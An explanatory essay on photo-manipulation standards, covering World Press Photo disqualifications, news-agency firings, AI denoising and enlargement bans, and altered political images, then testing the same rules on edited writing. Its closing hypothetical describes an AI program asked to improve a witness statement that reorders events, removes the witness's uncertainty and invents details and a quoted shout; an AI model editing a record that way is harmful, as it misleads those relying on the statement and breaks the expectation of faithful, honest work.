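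People disagree about whether the photographers meant to deceive anyone. World Press Photo argues that the removals were so small that the photographers can't have intended to mislead the jury about what a picture meant. That's plausible, but a photographer can also mislead a jury about his skill. Knight thought that one of the excluded pictures could have been taken properly if the photographer had bent his knees a bit more. Tidying the picture afterwards let him compete with photographers who had framed theirs properly when they took them. Michele McNally, a juror in 2015, said that some changes looked like accidents at first, "and then you realise 'No, they're trying to deceive us here.'"

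### Erasing, darkening and layering

World Press Photo disqualified Stepan Rudik in 2010, the first year its judges could demand a RAW file. He had won third prize for a story about street fighting in Kyiv, shot for the Russian agency RIA Novosti. Someone alerted the organization after it had announced the results, and it asked him for the files.

Accounts differ on how a foot disappeared from one picture. PetaPixel's *World Press Photo Disqualifies Winner* (2010) reported that Rudik had removed the foot of one of the subjects. Fast Media Magazine's *World Press Photo Eliminates 20 Percent of Images for Manipulation*, a repost of a 2015 article, attributes the loss to "excessive burning". Rudik told Amateur Photographer (2010) that he had cropped the picture and retouched the foot, which belonged to a man who wasn't a subject of the cropped version. Photoxels' *Image alteration results in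 World Press Photo disqualification* reproduces World Press Photo's statement, which mentions only that "an element had been removed". The 2010 accounts from PetaPixel and Rudik fit retouching better than burning.

How Rudik removed the foot would matter a good deal today, even though viewers would see the same result. The organisation would exclude him without a vote for erasing it, but if he had darkened the corner until the foot was gone, he would need the support of only three of seven jurors under the 2016 voting rule.

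Paul Hansen's 2013 case depended on the difference between toning and compositing. His winning picture shows a funeral procession in a narrow alley in Gaza, with strong side light on the mourners' faces. Neil Krawetz, who writes the Hacker Factor blog, analysed the published image and concluded that Hansen had probably combined several pictures.

World Press Photo gave the RAW file to outside experts. Hany Farid and Kevin Connor found that Hansen had retouched colour and tone, both overall and in particular areas. But they saw "no evidence of significant photo manipulation or compositing", JTA's *Press photo group stands by accused Gaza photographer* (2013) reported. Another expert, Eduard de Kam, told the organisation that every pixel in the winning picture was in the same place as in the RAW file, according to The Local.

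Hansen's explanation, in Popular Science's *Was the 2013 World Press Photo Of The Year A Fake?* (2013), shows how the confusion could arise. He had developed the RAW file more than once, at different densities, and layered the results to even out the light in the alley. "It's the same file – developed over itself," he said. He did combine several images, but they all came from one exposure. Combining frames taken a second apart could have put a mourner beside someone he was never next to.

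According to British Journal of Photography's *World Press Photo controversy*, an article that called the picture a fake had 17,000 Facebook shares, while World Press Photo's clarification had 130. The file cleared Hansen of compositing but couldn't show whether he had toned the picture too much.

### What the news agencies did

News organisations have punished compositing more severely than any contest could. In March 2003 Brian Walski, a Los Angeles Times photographer in Iraq, sent in a picture of a British soldier gesturing to a crowd of civilians near Basra while a man approaches with a child in his arms. He had combined two frames taken moments apart. Everyone in the picture was really there, but the soldier's gesture and the man's approach didn't coincide in the way the picture suggests. An employee at another newspaper noticed that some of the civilians appeared twice, and the Los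 Angeles Times fired Walski.

In August 2006, Adnan Hajj, a freelance photographer for Reuters, used a cloning tool to copy smoke over a picture of Beirut after an Israeli air strike, which made the damage look worse than it was. Bloggers noticed that some of the puffs were identical. Hajj said he had only been trying to clean up dust marks, which was the one legitimate use of the tool. Reuters then found that he had also added flares to a picture of an Israeli jet. It stopped working with him, withdrew all 920 of his pictures, and published a stricter list of Photoshop rules the following January.

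Narciso Contreras was on the AP team that won a Pulitzer Prize in 2013 for its pictures of the Syrian war. That September he photographed a rebel fighter and erased a minor detail, a colleague's video camera, from the corner of the frame. When he told his editors in January 2014, AP cut ties with him. It also checked nearly 500 other pictures he had filed and found no more alterations, but still removed them all from its public archive.

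AP's strictness about small removals is easy to understand, but deleting the rest of the photographer's work is harder to defend. Those pictures documented a war, and AP had just checked them and found no alterations. The public lost access to them because he had removed a video camera from a different photograph.

In March 2024 the agencies applied the same standard to a picture that wasn't taken as journalism. Kensington Palace released a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her three children for Britain's Mother's Day. AP, Reuters, AFP and others distributed it, then told their clients within hours to stop using it, because details such as the edge of Princess Charlotte's sleeve didn't line up. The princess apologised the next day and said that, like many amateurs, she sometimes experimented with editing.

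Tidying a sleeve in a family portrait would normally harm nobody. But the princess had been out of public view for weeks after an operation, and people were treating the picture as evidence that she was well, so it served as a record whether or not the palace intended it to. The agencies couldn't fire anyone at the palace, but AFP said it no longer considered the palace a trusted source. The palace didn't release the unedited file, which might have shown how little had changed.

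Walski, Hajj and the princess were caught because their editing was clumsy. Contreras was caught because he confessed, after his edit had gone unnoticed for nearly four months at one of the world's largest news agencies. The known cases are a poor guide to how often photographers composite news pictures, because they wouldn't include a careful retoucher who kept quiet.

### Staged scenes and a false address

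In 2015, World Press Photo disqualified Giovanni Troilo's prize-winning series on Charleroi because one picture had been taken in Brussels. Another picture in the series, of a couple having sex in a car at night, had already caused trouble. Troilo said the man was his cousin, who had agreed to be photographed. World Press Photo's position was that the cousin had planned to have sex in the car whether or not Troilo was involved.

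Jim Colton, a former chair of the contest, didn't believe that this moment was unstaged. In an open letter reprinted by L'Œil de la Photographie (2015), he pointed out that the headlights were on and that the inside of the car was lit from below, not from the roof. He asked who would leave the lights on during clandestine sex. The question is fair, but it doesn't prove that Troilo told the couple what to do. World Press Photo let the award stand.

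The false location settled the matter in a day or so. When World Press Photo learned that Troilo had taken a picture of a painter with live models in Molenbeek, it asked him, and he confirmed it by phone and email. British Journal of Photography's *World Press withdraws more images* (2015) first reports that the contest excluded the work because it was staged, but the official statement it quotes gives only the falsified location as the reason. Most of the people who objected to the series cared about the staging, and World Press Photo never ruled against Troilo on that.

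Two years later the contest had a formal procedure for such complaints, but it got no further. Ramin Talaie, a photographer, accused Hossein Fatemi of staging pictures in *An Iranian Journey*, which had won second prize for long-term projects. Talaie listed 23 photographs, but the contest looked only at the six in the winning entry. It commissioned Santiago Lyon, who had chaired the 2013 jury, to interview both men and five people with direct knowledge of how Fatemi had made the pictures.

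The post-award jury concluded that the evidence was insufficient. World Press Photo wanted proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", the criminal-court standard, which seems high for a photography prize, but a lower standard wouldn't have made the evidence much better. Talaie hadn't been in Iran since 2009 and was passing on what other photographers had told him, and by his own account the country's photojournalists had many grudges against one another. A photographer's friends also have reasons to protect him. Lyon had no file to compare with the picture to see who was right.

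World Press Photo reported that its fact-checkers had found no problems with any of the winning or nominated pictures in its 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2020 contests. The 2017 winners included Fatemi's. The more likely explanation is that staging is hard to find by checking the details in a caption, because a photographer who has staged a scene can still get the date and the town right. It's also possible that photographers who get that far almost never stage anything.

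### Did photographers know where the line was?

In his letter, Colton congratulated World Press Photo on excluding a fifth of the finalists in 2015, but thought it had done photographers a disservice by not showing what the excluded finalists had done wrong. He asked how future entrants could know what toning was acceptable if nobody showed or explained the unacceptable kind. He also asked why Sarker Protick's prize-winning pictures, which to his eye looked "nothing like reality", didn't count as altered.

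McNally said that each excluded photographer got a letter with the evidence for the exclusion. Everyone else had to guess what was prohibited, because the industry hadn't defined its standards.

Along with its revised rules for the 2016 contest, World Press Photo published videos with examples of forbidden changes. It promoted them on social media, linked to them from the page where photographers submitted their work, and counted 23,569 views. The videos only partly addressed Colton's complaint. They reproduce the changes photographers had made, but on different pictures, so the public still can't see the excluded work and judge whether the jury was fair.

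Ignorance does not seem to have been the main problem. Cloning fell at first, from 12% of the checked entries to 4%, but it rose to 8% in 2017 and nearly 13% in 2018, with the videos still online. Several photographers removed almost exactly the things the videos had told them not to remove. In 2016 those who had cloned often apologised, and some said they had sent the wrong file. People who have been caught will naturally prefer to admit carelessness rather than dishonesty, but either one suggests that they knew the rule. The contest had forbidden altering the content of a picture since before Rudik's disqualification, and it's hard to see what more explanation would have achieved.

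Colton's argument was stronger on toning. Exclusions for it rose from 8% to at least 13% in 2016, the first year of the videos. That isn't quite a fair test of the videos, because jurors watched them too and may have become stricter as a result. World Press Photo thought that juries were getting stricter about colour, but it admitted in 2016 that the subject needed more discussion and that much of the trouble came from badly done conversions to black and white. A video can show an obvious excess, such as a crowd vanishing into black, but a photographer can't learn from it whether his own sky is slightly too dark.

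Colton's example of Protick's pictures is weaker than it looks. World Press Photo compares an entry with the camera file, not with the scene itself, and it lets photographers use exposure settings creatively. A picture that was very pale in the camera can therefore pass, while one exposed normally and bleached to the same paleness afterwards might fail. Colton couldn't know which kind Protick's were, because the contest examines the files confidentially. His objection could still stand as a criticism of the rule, since viewers see the same pale picture either way.

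### Which rule was easiest to enforce

The ban on adding and removing things was by far the easiest rule to enforce, because the camera file shows what has changed. World Press Photo said the 2016 jury needed little debate over cloning, however small the change, but argued at length over toning. By 2018 the organization could take decisions about adding and removing away from the jury altogether, which is hard to imagine for toning. In 2015 Martin had said that adding or removing something was "clearly" wrong, but that he didn't know what to say about darkened corners, which photographers had always produced in the darkroom.

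Checking a photo is easy only with the original file. Krawetz didn't have Hansen's and got it wrong, and the agencies didn't have the princess's and had to judge by a sleeve. The contest reliably catches missing spots of light but has almost no way to catch a staged scene, however misleading the scene is.

One kind of edit in the 2024 contest fits badly into this scheme. The jury excluded two entries because the photographers had made heavy use of Denoise, an AI tool that removes grain from pictures taken in poor light. World Press Photo allows limited use, but says that at full strength the tool adds new information to the image. Although that is an objection to added content, the contest counted both entries among its 29 toning cases and let the jury decide. Denoise alters pixels all over the picture, so an analyst who compares the entry with the original finds small differences everywhere,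 and somebody has to judge when they amount to something the camera didn't record.

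## Which AI photo edits add something the camera did not record?

World Press Photo first wrote rules for AI tools in November 2023 and has kept most of them since. The 2026 version, in its *Judging Procedures*, requires every picture to come from a camera. Generated images and generative fill, which replaces part of a picture with pixels from a model, automatically disqualify an entry.

World Press Photo allows photographers to use some other AI tools within limits. Its examples are Denoise, automatic adjustments to levels, colour and contrast, and object selection, in which the software finds the outline of something such as a face so that the photographer can brighten it separately. These tools must not significantly change the image as a whole, introduce new information, or remove information that the camera captured. The organisation and the global jury decide how much use is too much.

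World Press Photo never allows AI enlargement with tools such as Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI, because they use generative models "that introduce new information to enlarge and sharpen images". Phone photographers must use the standard shooting mode. They can't use HDR, which merges several exposures, or portrait mode, which typically blurs the background with software. Creative lighting effects and panoramas are also banned.

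Object selection is easy to defend because the AI only determines where the edit goes. If the photographer brightens a face, whether she traced the outline by hand makes no difference to viewers. Denoising and enlargement are harder to tell apart, since both replace what the sensor recorded with a model's output.

### The exception for Open Format

World Press Photo's 2023 rules originally allowed some generated material in Open Format, a contest category for unconventional ways of telling a story. Many winners in that category had laid graphics and text over their pictures, and World Press Photo argued that it would be illogical to limit the tools people used for these non-photographic parts. It planned to accept generative AI as long as photographs made with a lens remained the source and central part of the work, and to ask entrants how much AI they had used.

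PetaPixel's *World Press Photo Contest Backtracks on AI After Photographer Backlash* describes an angry open letter, signed by scores of photojournalists, that called generated images "devoid of any connection to the real world". World Press Photo had added to the anger by posting a series of AI images on Instagram and asking whether one could win. On 20 November 2023, its *Rules change prohibits generative AI images in all categories* extended the ban on generative fill and fully generated images to the Open Format category. The 2026 contest had no Open Format category. For the 2027 contest, which opened for entries on 1 December 2026, World Press Photo's *Frequently asked questions* again rules out both generative fill and fully generated images.

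The original argument was partly right, since a generated map drawn over a photograph is no more misleading than a hand-drawn one. But the same tools can add a photorealistic crowd, and viewers would then have to work out which parts of the picture the camera recorded. The organisation could have allowed only generated material that looks like a drawing, but somebody would then have to judge what qualifies. The full ban is simpler, though it excludes a few harmless maps.

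The Associated Press took a similar line in its August 2023 standards on generative AI, which bar staff from using it to add or remove any element of a photograph. AP also does not distribute AI-generated images that it suspects of depicting reality falsely, unless the image is itself the subject of a story and is clearly labeled. The editing rule extends AP's old ban on compositing to a new tool. It works well for an erased bystander but less well for a denoiser, which alters nearly every pixel without adding anything that most people would call an element.

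Reuters' reliance on the methods "normally used" has a different weakness here, because AI denoising is now a standard feature of widely used photo software and a photographer could honestly call it normal.

### The origin test

The content test works best on things people can name, such as a foot or a lamp post. The origin test is more useful when software changes the whole picture slightly. This test is whether the new material came from the original or from a model's guess about what such pictures usually contain.

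Suppose a man in a photo is so far away that he covers only three grey pixels. The camera would have recorded the same three pixels whether or not he had a moustache, so a program working from this file cannot tell whether he has one. If the sharpened picture shows a moustache, the program added it, even if the man does have one.

The phrase "new information" can be misleading, because no edit can add information about the scene to the file unless it uses another record of the same scene. An enlarger adds new pixels, which viewers then mistake for information about the scene.

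Every digital photograph fails a very strict version of the test, because the camera computes most of its colour values, and a thin red thread could fall between the red sensors and vanish. Greis (2026), in *Is Banning AI in Photo Contests Consistent?*, uses this to argue, much as Campbell did, that no rendering is neutral. But the size of the guess matters. When a camera fills a gap by averaging the four readings around it, the result must lie within their range. A model that draws a face from three pixels can produce almost any face, and the result depends mostly on other people's photographs.

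Greis also objects that a ban on adding information would apply to colour correction, since a photographer can turn day into night, or change the colouring by which people identify an animal's species, without any AI. This is a good objection to relying on the origin test alone, because the test does not cover false colour that comes from the photographer rather than a model. World Press Photo's limit on hue would prohibit the change to the animal's colouring.

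A single edit can also pass one test and fail the other. If the courthouse photographer took another frame a minute later, after the bystander had left, she could cover him with the bare wall from that frame. The patch would pass the origin test because the wall is real, but the edit would fail the content test because it removed a man who was there. Heavy denoising can pass the content test and fail the origin test, because it adds and removes no objects, but the texture of a coat may come entirely from the model.

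### Sixteen pixels from one

The need for a model to guess is clearest when it enlarges a photo. If a photographer makes a picture four times as wide and four times as high, the program must produce 16 pixels for every one the camera recorded. A picture of 1,000 by 750 pixels therefore goes from 750,000 recorded pixels to 12 million.

Suppose a recorded pixel has a brightness of 100, and each of the sixteen new pixels that replace it can be either 50 or 150. Any pattern with eight dark pixels and eight light ones averages 100, and there are 12,870 such patterns. Some have vertical stripes, like a railing, some have horizontal stripes, like a blind, and most look like gravel. The surrounding pixels make many of these patterns unlikely, because a railing usually continues from one pixel to the next, but they rarely leave only one plausible pattern.

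An editor might check the enlarged picture by shrinking it back to its old size and comparing it with the original. This catches crude errors, such as a face that has become too bright. It won't show whether the railing was a blind, because all 12,870 patterns shrink to the same pixel.

An enlargement program can average the possible patterns rather than choose one, and the average of thousands of patterns is close to flat grey. This is why old enlargement methods give blurry pictures. People dislike blur, so developers built programs that pick one sharp pattern.

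### Why looking real costs accuracy

Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli (2018) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that this problem is general and that better engineering can't remove it. They separate two goals of restoration. Low distortion means that a restored picture is, on average, close to the true one. High perceptual quality means that restored pictures, taken as a collection, closely resemble real pictures.

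In their notation, X is the true picture, X̂ the restored one and Y the damaged one that the program receives. For each permitted level of distortion D, they look for the restoration method whose outputs are most like real pictures:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), over all methods with E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Here Δ measures the difference between two pictures, E is the average, and d measures how far the statistical distribution of the restored pictures is from that of real ones. A small P means realistic results. Blau and Michaeli proved that P(D) never rises as D grows, and that its curve is convex if d is convex in its second argument. Where the curve slopes, developers of a method already on it can make the pictures look more real only by making them less accurate.

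An example with one number shows how this happens. Let X be the difference in brightness between a small patch of a scene and its surroundings, normally distributed and measured in units that give it an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The camera records Y = X + N, where N is random noise with a variance of 1, and a program has to estimate X from Y.

The most accurate estimate is Y/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5, because half of the variation in the reading is noise. Y has a variance of 2, and halving it divides the variance by four, so the estimates have a variance of only 0.5, compared with 1 for real patches. A whole picture restored this way has weak contrast between neighbouring patches and looks too smooth.

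The program could instead divide Y by √2, which gives the results a variance of 1, the same as real patches. The mean squared error is then 1 + 1 − 2/√2, or about 0.59, so the natural look reduces accuracy slightly.

Generative programs tend to take the riskier approach of choosing a plausible value at random. Given the reading, the true value has an average of Y/2 and a variance of 0.5, so the program takes Y/2 and adds a random amount with that variance. The results again look natural, but the random amount adds to the existing error, and the mean squared error becomes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. Blau and Michaeli showed that perfect realism never requires more than double the lowest possible mean squared error.

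If the camera reads 2, the most accurate estimate is 1 and the scaled estimate is about 1.4 every time the program runs. The random method might give 0.4 on one run and 1.6 on the next. The scaled estimate stretches what the camera recorded, much like raising the contrast, while the random one adds something that was never in the file.

The same sums with different amounts of noise give the following errors:

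| Variance of the noise | Most accurate estimate | Scaled to look natural | Plausible value at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| No reading at all | 1.00 | Nothing to scale | 2.00 |

When a photo has hardly any noise, every method is nearly right, so the choice hardly matters. When the camera recorded nothing in a patch, filling it with a natural-looking guess has twice the error of leaving it flat. The guess also looks like a good photograph, so viewers can't see that detail is missing as they could with a flat patch.

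Pixel values in real pictures aren't independent draws from a normal distribution, and a program can infer a lot about one patch from the patches around it. The errors in the table therefore aren't estimates for Photoshop, but they show that how much a program invents depends on how much the camera recorded, which is useful for judging denoising.

### How much detail do the programs invent?

Researchers can measure invented detail by shrinking a sharp photograph, having a program enlarge it again, and comparing the result with the original. *Hallucination Score* (2025), by Weiming Ren and colleagues, found that the usual measures miss much of this invented detail. Accuracy measures give lower scores for harmless changes in texture, and visual quality measures give higher scores for sharpness even when the detail is false. The team instead had a model that handles both images and text rate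 how poorly the enlarged details matched the original, and its ratings agreed closely with people's.

A picture can therefore score well on quality and still contain things that weren't there. The method requires the true picture, which an editor with one blurry file does not have. If the program uses random numbers, she can run it several times and see which details change. Those details are guesses, but the ones that stay the same might be guesses too, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

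An American court faced this problem in *Washington v. Puloka* (2024). Joshua Puloka, accused of killing three people outside a bar near Seattle, said he had acted in self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a phone video that a videographer had sharpened with Topaz Video AI. The sharpened frames had about sixteen times as many pixels as the originals, the same ratio as enlarging an image fourfold in both width and height.

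The judge excluded the enhanced video. Washington courts admit new scientific methods only if the relevant experts generally accept them, and forensic video analysts didn't accept this one. The judge wrote that the method showed what the AI model "thinks" should be shown, and worried that the jury would have to sit through a trial about the software. He did not find that any particular detail in the video was false, and didn't need to, because Puloka's lawyers were offering the video as evidence and nobody could show which details came from the phone.

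The jury could still watch the original, so the defence lost only the clearer version. Excluding it seems right in a shooting case, where the position of a hand for a fraction of a second can determine whether someone acted in self-defence. The same standard would be far too strict for someone who wants a larger print of a wedding photo.

### Is it consistent to allow denoising and ban enlargement?

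Both tools rely on what a model learnt from other pictures, so World Press Photo can't defend its rule by saying that only one of them guesses. Greis rightly points out that people call both "AI modification" although they change a picture's relation to the scene in different ways, but that difference is partly a matter of degree.

The best defence of denoising is that the software starts with a reading at every pixel. If the noise is mild, that reading leaves little room for invention, as in the top row of the table. An enlarger has to fill in detail finer than the camera's pixels, and it has to guess that detail from the surrounding pixels. Enlarged entries are also harder to check, because analysts can compare a denoised entry with the camera file pixel by pixel but have nothing to compare the added detail with.

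There is also a practical argument for the ban. Photographers who work at night often need some noise reduction to make a picture legible, but a contest entrant has little need for sixteen times as many pixels, so the ban hardly affects honest photographers.

Denoising is harder to defend when the light is poor. A photograph of a refugee boat at night, taken at very high sensitivity, might be so noisy that the sensor data reveals almost nothing about one face. A denoiser that gives this face sharp eyes and a mouth is doing much the same as an enlarger that builds a face from three pixels. Modest enlargement of a well-lit picture might invent less. A rule based on the amount of guessing would therefore sometimes allow the enlargement and reject the denoising.

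World Press Photo's limit on "new information" would let a jury reject the boat picture, and its 2024 jury did reject two entries for heavy Denoise. But the rule bars tools from introducing new information while permitting Denoise "up to a limited extent", which suggests that a little invention is fine. Only this looser reading is workable, because a denoiser that introduced nothing would either leave the grain or blur it.

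World Press Photo's list of banned tools includes Topaz Photo AI, which removes noise and sharpens as well as enlarging. On a plain reading, the ban disqualifies a photographer who uses it for light denoising but not one who does the same with Adobe's Denoise. The reason World Press Photo gives for the ban also doesn't fit every enlarger. Adobe introduced Super Resolution in 2021, before its generative fill, and a network trained mainly for accuracy tends to produce a smooth average rather than a random sharp pattern. It can still be wrong, but it is less likely to add convincing false detail.

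A better rule would be based on the result of the edit. For example, the organisers could exclude an entry if it shows a recognisable feature, such as an expression or a line of lettering, that nobody can make out in the camera file under any ordinary setting. The analysts already do something similar for toning when they lighten the original to see what was in its shadows. The jury would still have to argue about borderline cases, but the argument would be about what the picture shows rather than which software was used.

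### Phones and the limits of the camera file

In *Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as a Photograph*, Dewis complains that the rule for phones excludes a good deal of honest photography. In HDR and portrait mode, the light did hit the sensor, and an HDR picture can be closer to what people saw than a single exposure with a blank white sky.

HDR seems to raise little concern under the origin test, because its material comes from several records of the same scene. But if people are moving, the phone can combine an arm from one exposure with a ball from another, which is compositing on a very small scale. Portrait mode instead estimates where the person ends and blurs the rest, which can obscure a sign or a second person that the sensor recorded sharply.

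The rule may also be impossible to follow. Dewis notes that every phone now does HDR automatically. If the standard mode also merges exposures, a photographer can turn off every named feature to comply and still submit a picture that the phone built from several frames.

A phone can add invented detail before there is a file to check. In 2023 a Reddit user blurred a picture of the moon until its finer craters were gone, displayed it on a computer screen, and photographed the screen with a Samsung phone. The phone's picture showed craters that were missing from the blurred one. Samsung said that its software recognises the moon and uses AI to enhance the details. This happened in the ordinary photo mode, so a ban on special modes wouldn't stop it. The analysts wouldn't catch it by comparing an entry with its camera file either, because the craters would be in both.

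The moon is a harmless example because everyone knows what it looks like and it always shows us the same side. A phone that did this to a distant face or a number plate would be much more dangerous, and the photographer might not know it had happened.

### Enhanced pictures of the Minneapolis shootings

In January 2026, federal immigration officers shot dead Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, in separate incidents that bystanders filmed. Fortune (2026) reported that people across the political spectrum then shared a deluge of AI-edited imagery. Some were trying to see the events more clearly.

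The officer who shot Good had covered the lower part of his face. People asked AI tools to remove the covering, then circulated the resulting faces and accused men who had nothing to do with the shooting. The origin test is easy to apply here because no camera had recorded his mouth or chin, so every version of them came from a model. Sharper video wouldn't have helped, since the covering would still have hidden them.

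An AI-enhanced still of Pretti's shooting is harder to classify, because most of what it shows did happen. Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor, apparently without knowing that AI had altered it. One of the officers has no head. That error might alert viewers to the alteration, but the program also redrew the hands and faces, where a mistake would be harder to notice.

The blurry frame was better evidence than the clear still because people were using the footage to argue about what Pretti had in his hand. The answer lay in a small, blurred area of the frame, where the program had to fill in the most missing detail. The effect test therefore doesn't justify the still, even if viewers came away with a broadly correct idea of what happened.

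### Changed expressions

In the same month, the White House posted a picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong with tears added. Anybody can identify the addition by comparing the picture with the original post, without a theory of image restoration. AFP's *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) noted that the White House hadn't disclosed the change, so the picture fails the disclosure test as well as the content and effect tests.

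The photograph that Donald Trump posted of Xi Jinping's arrival in the United States is less straightforward. Trump met the Chinese president at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland on 23 September 2026, and a B-1 bomber flew over them. Agency photographs show Trump grimacing as it passed, but in the picture he posted on Truth Social the next day, he stands straight and salutes.

A changed expression alone wouldn't prove much, since expressions can change within a second and a different photographer might have caught a better moment. Other details are harder to explain that way. Madsen (2026), in *Trump delte manipuleret billede*, reported that one of Trump's gloves had apparently disappeared and that the aircraft, parts of the background and Xi himself looked different. Artuch (2026), in *Trump vuelve a publicar una imagen falsa editada con IA*, a fact-check for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, concluded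 that someone had manipulated the image with AI. AFP's *Trump's photo of Xi greeting carries signs of AI* said, a little more cautiously, that it appeared to be altered.

Nobody had published the file behind Trump's version, so journalists used agency pictures and live footage of the same event in place of the original. This works for a state visit with dozens of cameras, but it wouldn't work for the only picture of an arrest in an empty street.

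The woman behind Trump shows how an invented face can mislead readers. Madsen wrote that people had identified her in the real scene as Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol, but that her face and clothes were different in Trump's version. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* took the same figure for Natalie Harp, a close aide to Trump. If a model generated the face, it isn't a picture of either woman. The person who made the edit may have cared only about Trump's expression, but it gave readers the wrong idea of who stood behind him.

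The Jerusalem Post also reported that the two first ladies, who were at the event, are missing from the picture, though it couldn't tell whether someone had erased them or they were outside the frame. Under the content test, cropping them out would be acceptable but erasing them would not, and there is no way to be sure which happened without the file. The picture fails the test either way because of the glove and the faces.

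As of 25 September neither Trump nor the White House had commented, and it wasn't clear who had made the changes. Trump may not have known about them. The picture misleads people equally either way, but anyone who posts a picture as a record of a state visit should be able to say where it came from.

### A prize-winner at a state fair

In September 2026 a heavily AI-edited image won first place in a state fair's photography competition. According to gen-ai.news' *Photographers Outraged After Heavily AI-Edited Image Wins State Fair Photo Competition* (2026), other photographers complained that it had crossed the line into AI art, and the organisers promised to change the rules for the following year.

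The origin test can show that much of a winning landscape at a state fair came from a model, but this doesn't make the picture a fake, because visitors don't usually treat it as evidence of anything. The complaint is mainly about credit, because the other entrants thought they were competing on composition, light and timing. If the rules didn't mention AI, the winner may not have broken any.

Greis suspects that bans on AI sometimes protect a profession's familiar tools more than the honesty of the image. Some competitions allow extensive editing, including a sky made by hand, but disqualify someone for doing the same thing with a generative tool. That would be incoherent as a rule against deception, but it makes sense as a rule about skill, just as a running race can ban bicycles without implying that they're dishonest. The organisers only have to say that they're judging skill.

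Organisers also have to be able to enforce the rule. Greis warns that where they don't check every entry, they may punish only the people whose pictures attract attention online, which makes enforcement a matter of chance. A state fair could ask only its prize-winners for the camera file, which is much less work than checking everyone, but it would have to announce this before people entered.

### Pictures with no camera at all

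The origin test is easiest to apply to a wholly synthetic scene, since everything in it comes from a model, but the result alone doesn't settle whether the image is honest. When World Press Photo planned its Open Format exception, it defined a photograph as something that "captures light on a sensor or film". Under this definition, a generated image can't be a photograph however good it looks, though it can still be an honest illustration.

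The eyewitness connects the reconstructed prison cell to a real one, so the open letter's claim that such images have no connection to the real world goes too far. Whether a picture like this counts as fabrication depends mostly on the disclosure test, and losing its caption does more damage than it would to a photograph.

Disclosure probably isn't enough for some kinds of picture, such as satellite images. People use them to find out whether a bridge is standing or where an army has parked its tanks, and few of them could go and check. Dewis recounts that Google withdrew an AI image feature from Google Earth a day after launch because people were using it to generate photorealistic satellite pictures that broke Google's policies.

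## Can the same rules be applied to writing?

World Press Photo's analysts can spot an erased handbag by comparing the picture with the camera file. Most writing has no such original. A camera records a scene before the photographer edits the picture, so the record is easy to separate from the editing. A witness who writes down what he saw records and edits at the same time, from memory, so the first version anyone else can read is already edited.

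A camera file also shows both what was in front of the lens and what the picture looked like before anyone changed it. For a written article, that information is in separate documents. When a reporter interviews somebody, the recording shows what was said, and her draft shows what she wrote before a program changed it. An editor can compare the article with the draft to see what the program changed, but needs the recording to check whether the article is true, because the reporter may have misheard it and put the mistake in her draft.

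### What can a text be compared with?

News reports are usually the easiest texts to check. The reporter may have recordings, notes and court papers, and the people she quotes can read the article and object. A scientific paper's data, code and cited works will expose a wrong average or an invented reference, but they are less useful for checking the discussion section, where the authors explain what the results mean. Often that section can only be compared with the authors' own draft.

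These rules are harder to apply to a memoir. Letters and diaries can show what year the family moved, but a conversation in the kitchen thirty years ago survives only in the memories of the people who were there, and they may disagree. Most readers know that memoirists reconstruct dialogue. The author's draft can't show whether the conversation took place, but it does show whether the smell of burnt toast came from the author's memory or was added by the AI.

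Some texts have no original, even when a person wrote much of them. Someone who writes by trading sentences with a chatbot never has a draft that is only her own. If she saves the conversation, others can at least see which sentences she typed.

Texts are easier to compare than photographs when there is a draft. A word processor can list every word that changed, including any that a chatbot altered when asked only to fix the spelling, but someone still has to decide which changes matter.

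### Six edits to a witness statement

Suppose the witness to the road accident writes a fuller statement of 60 words:

> I was at the bus stop. A man was cycling past the shops. I think he fell. A car came round the corner and didn't stop. I ran over and he said, "I'm, no, I'm all right, I just, it was my fault I think." His sleeve was torn. I rang an ambulence and waited with him untill it arrived.

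He asks an AI program to improve it, and the program makes six edits. It corrects "ambulence" and "untill". It moves the car to the beginning for a stronger opening, so the cyclist now falls after the car has gone by. It changes "I think he fell" to "he fell". It adds that the road was wet and the traffic heavy. It tidies the cyclist's words to "I'm all right. It was my fault, I think." It gives a woman at the bus stop a line, "He's not stopping!"

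The table applies the tests from photography to each edit. The disclosure test is applied as if the statement ended with the words "edited with AI".

| Edit | Content | Degree | Effect | Origin | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling corrected | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not needed |
| Car moved to the beginning | Fail | Hard to apply | Fail | Pass | Too vague |
| "I think he fell" becomes "he fell" | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass, wrongly | Too vague |
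| Wet road and traffic added | Fail | Doesn't apply | Fail | Fail | Too vague |
| Cyclist's words tidied | Fail, if strict | Pass | Pass | Pass | Too vague, but little harm |
| Woman's shout invented | Fail | Doesn't apply | Fail | Fail | Too vague |

The comparison with photography holds for the most and least innocent edits. Correcting the spelling is like removing dust from a scan, because the witness never meant to record the misspelling. Adding the woman's shout is plainly compositing, like pasting her into a picture. Adding the wet road is compositing too, and it doesn't belong in the statement even if the road was wet, because an insurer will think the witness reported it.

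It breaks down when the program uses only the witness's own words. World Press Photo can forbid rearranging anything because photographers rarely need to. Editors of prose routinely move sentences, and a rule against moving, adding or deleting words would forbid editing altogether. The content test has to apply to claims instead, such as what happened, in what order, and how sure the speaker was. An editor could then move the bus stop to the last line but not move the car, because that would make readers assume the car knocked the man off his bicycle.

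But this loses the test's best feature, which is that analysts can apply it without understanding the content. They can find a missing shadow without knowing what a photograph is about, but they have to understand a statement to tell whether moving a sentence changed its claim.

Dropping "I think" is closer to toning. Between "I think he fell" and "he fell" are steps such as "he seems to have fallen" and "he must have fallen", each a slightly stronger claim, much as a printer can darken the corner of a photograph gradually. Copy editors often cut "I think" from opinion columns, and rightly, since readers know a column is opinion. In a witness statement, however, "I think" separates what the witness saw from what he worked out afterwards.

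The origin test doesn't catch this edit or the moved car, because every remaining word came from the witness. An edit can make a statement false without adding a word, whereas a model that guesses part of a photograph has to add new pixels. The closest equivalent in photography is the crop that leaves out two hundred protesters.

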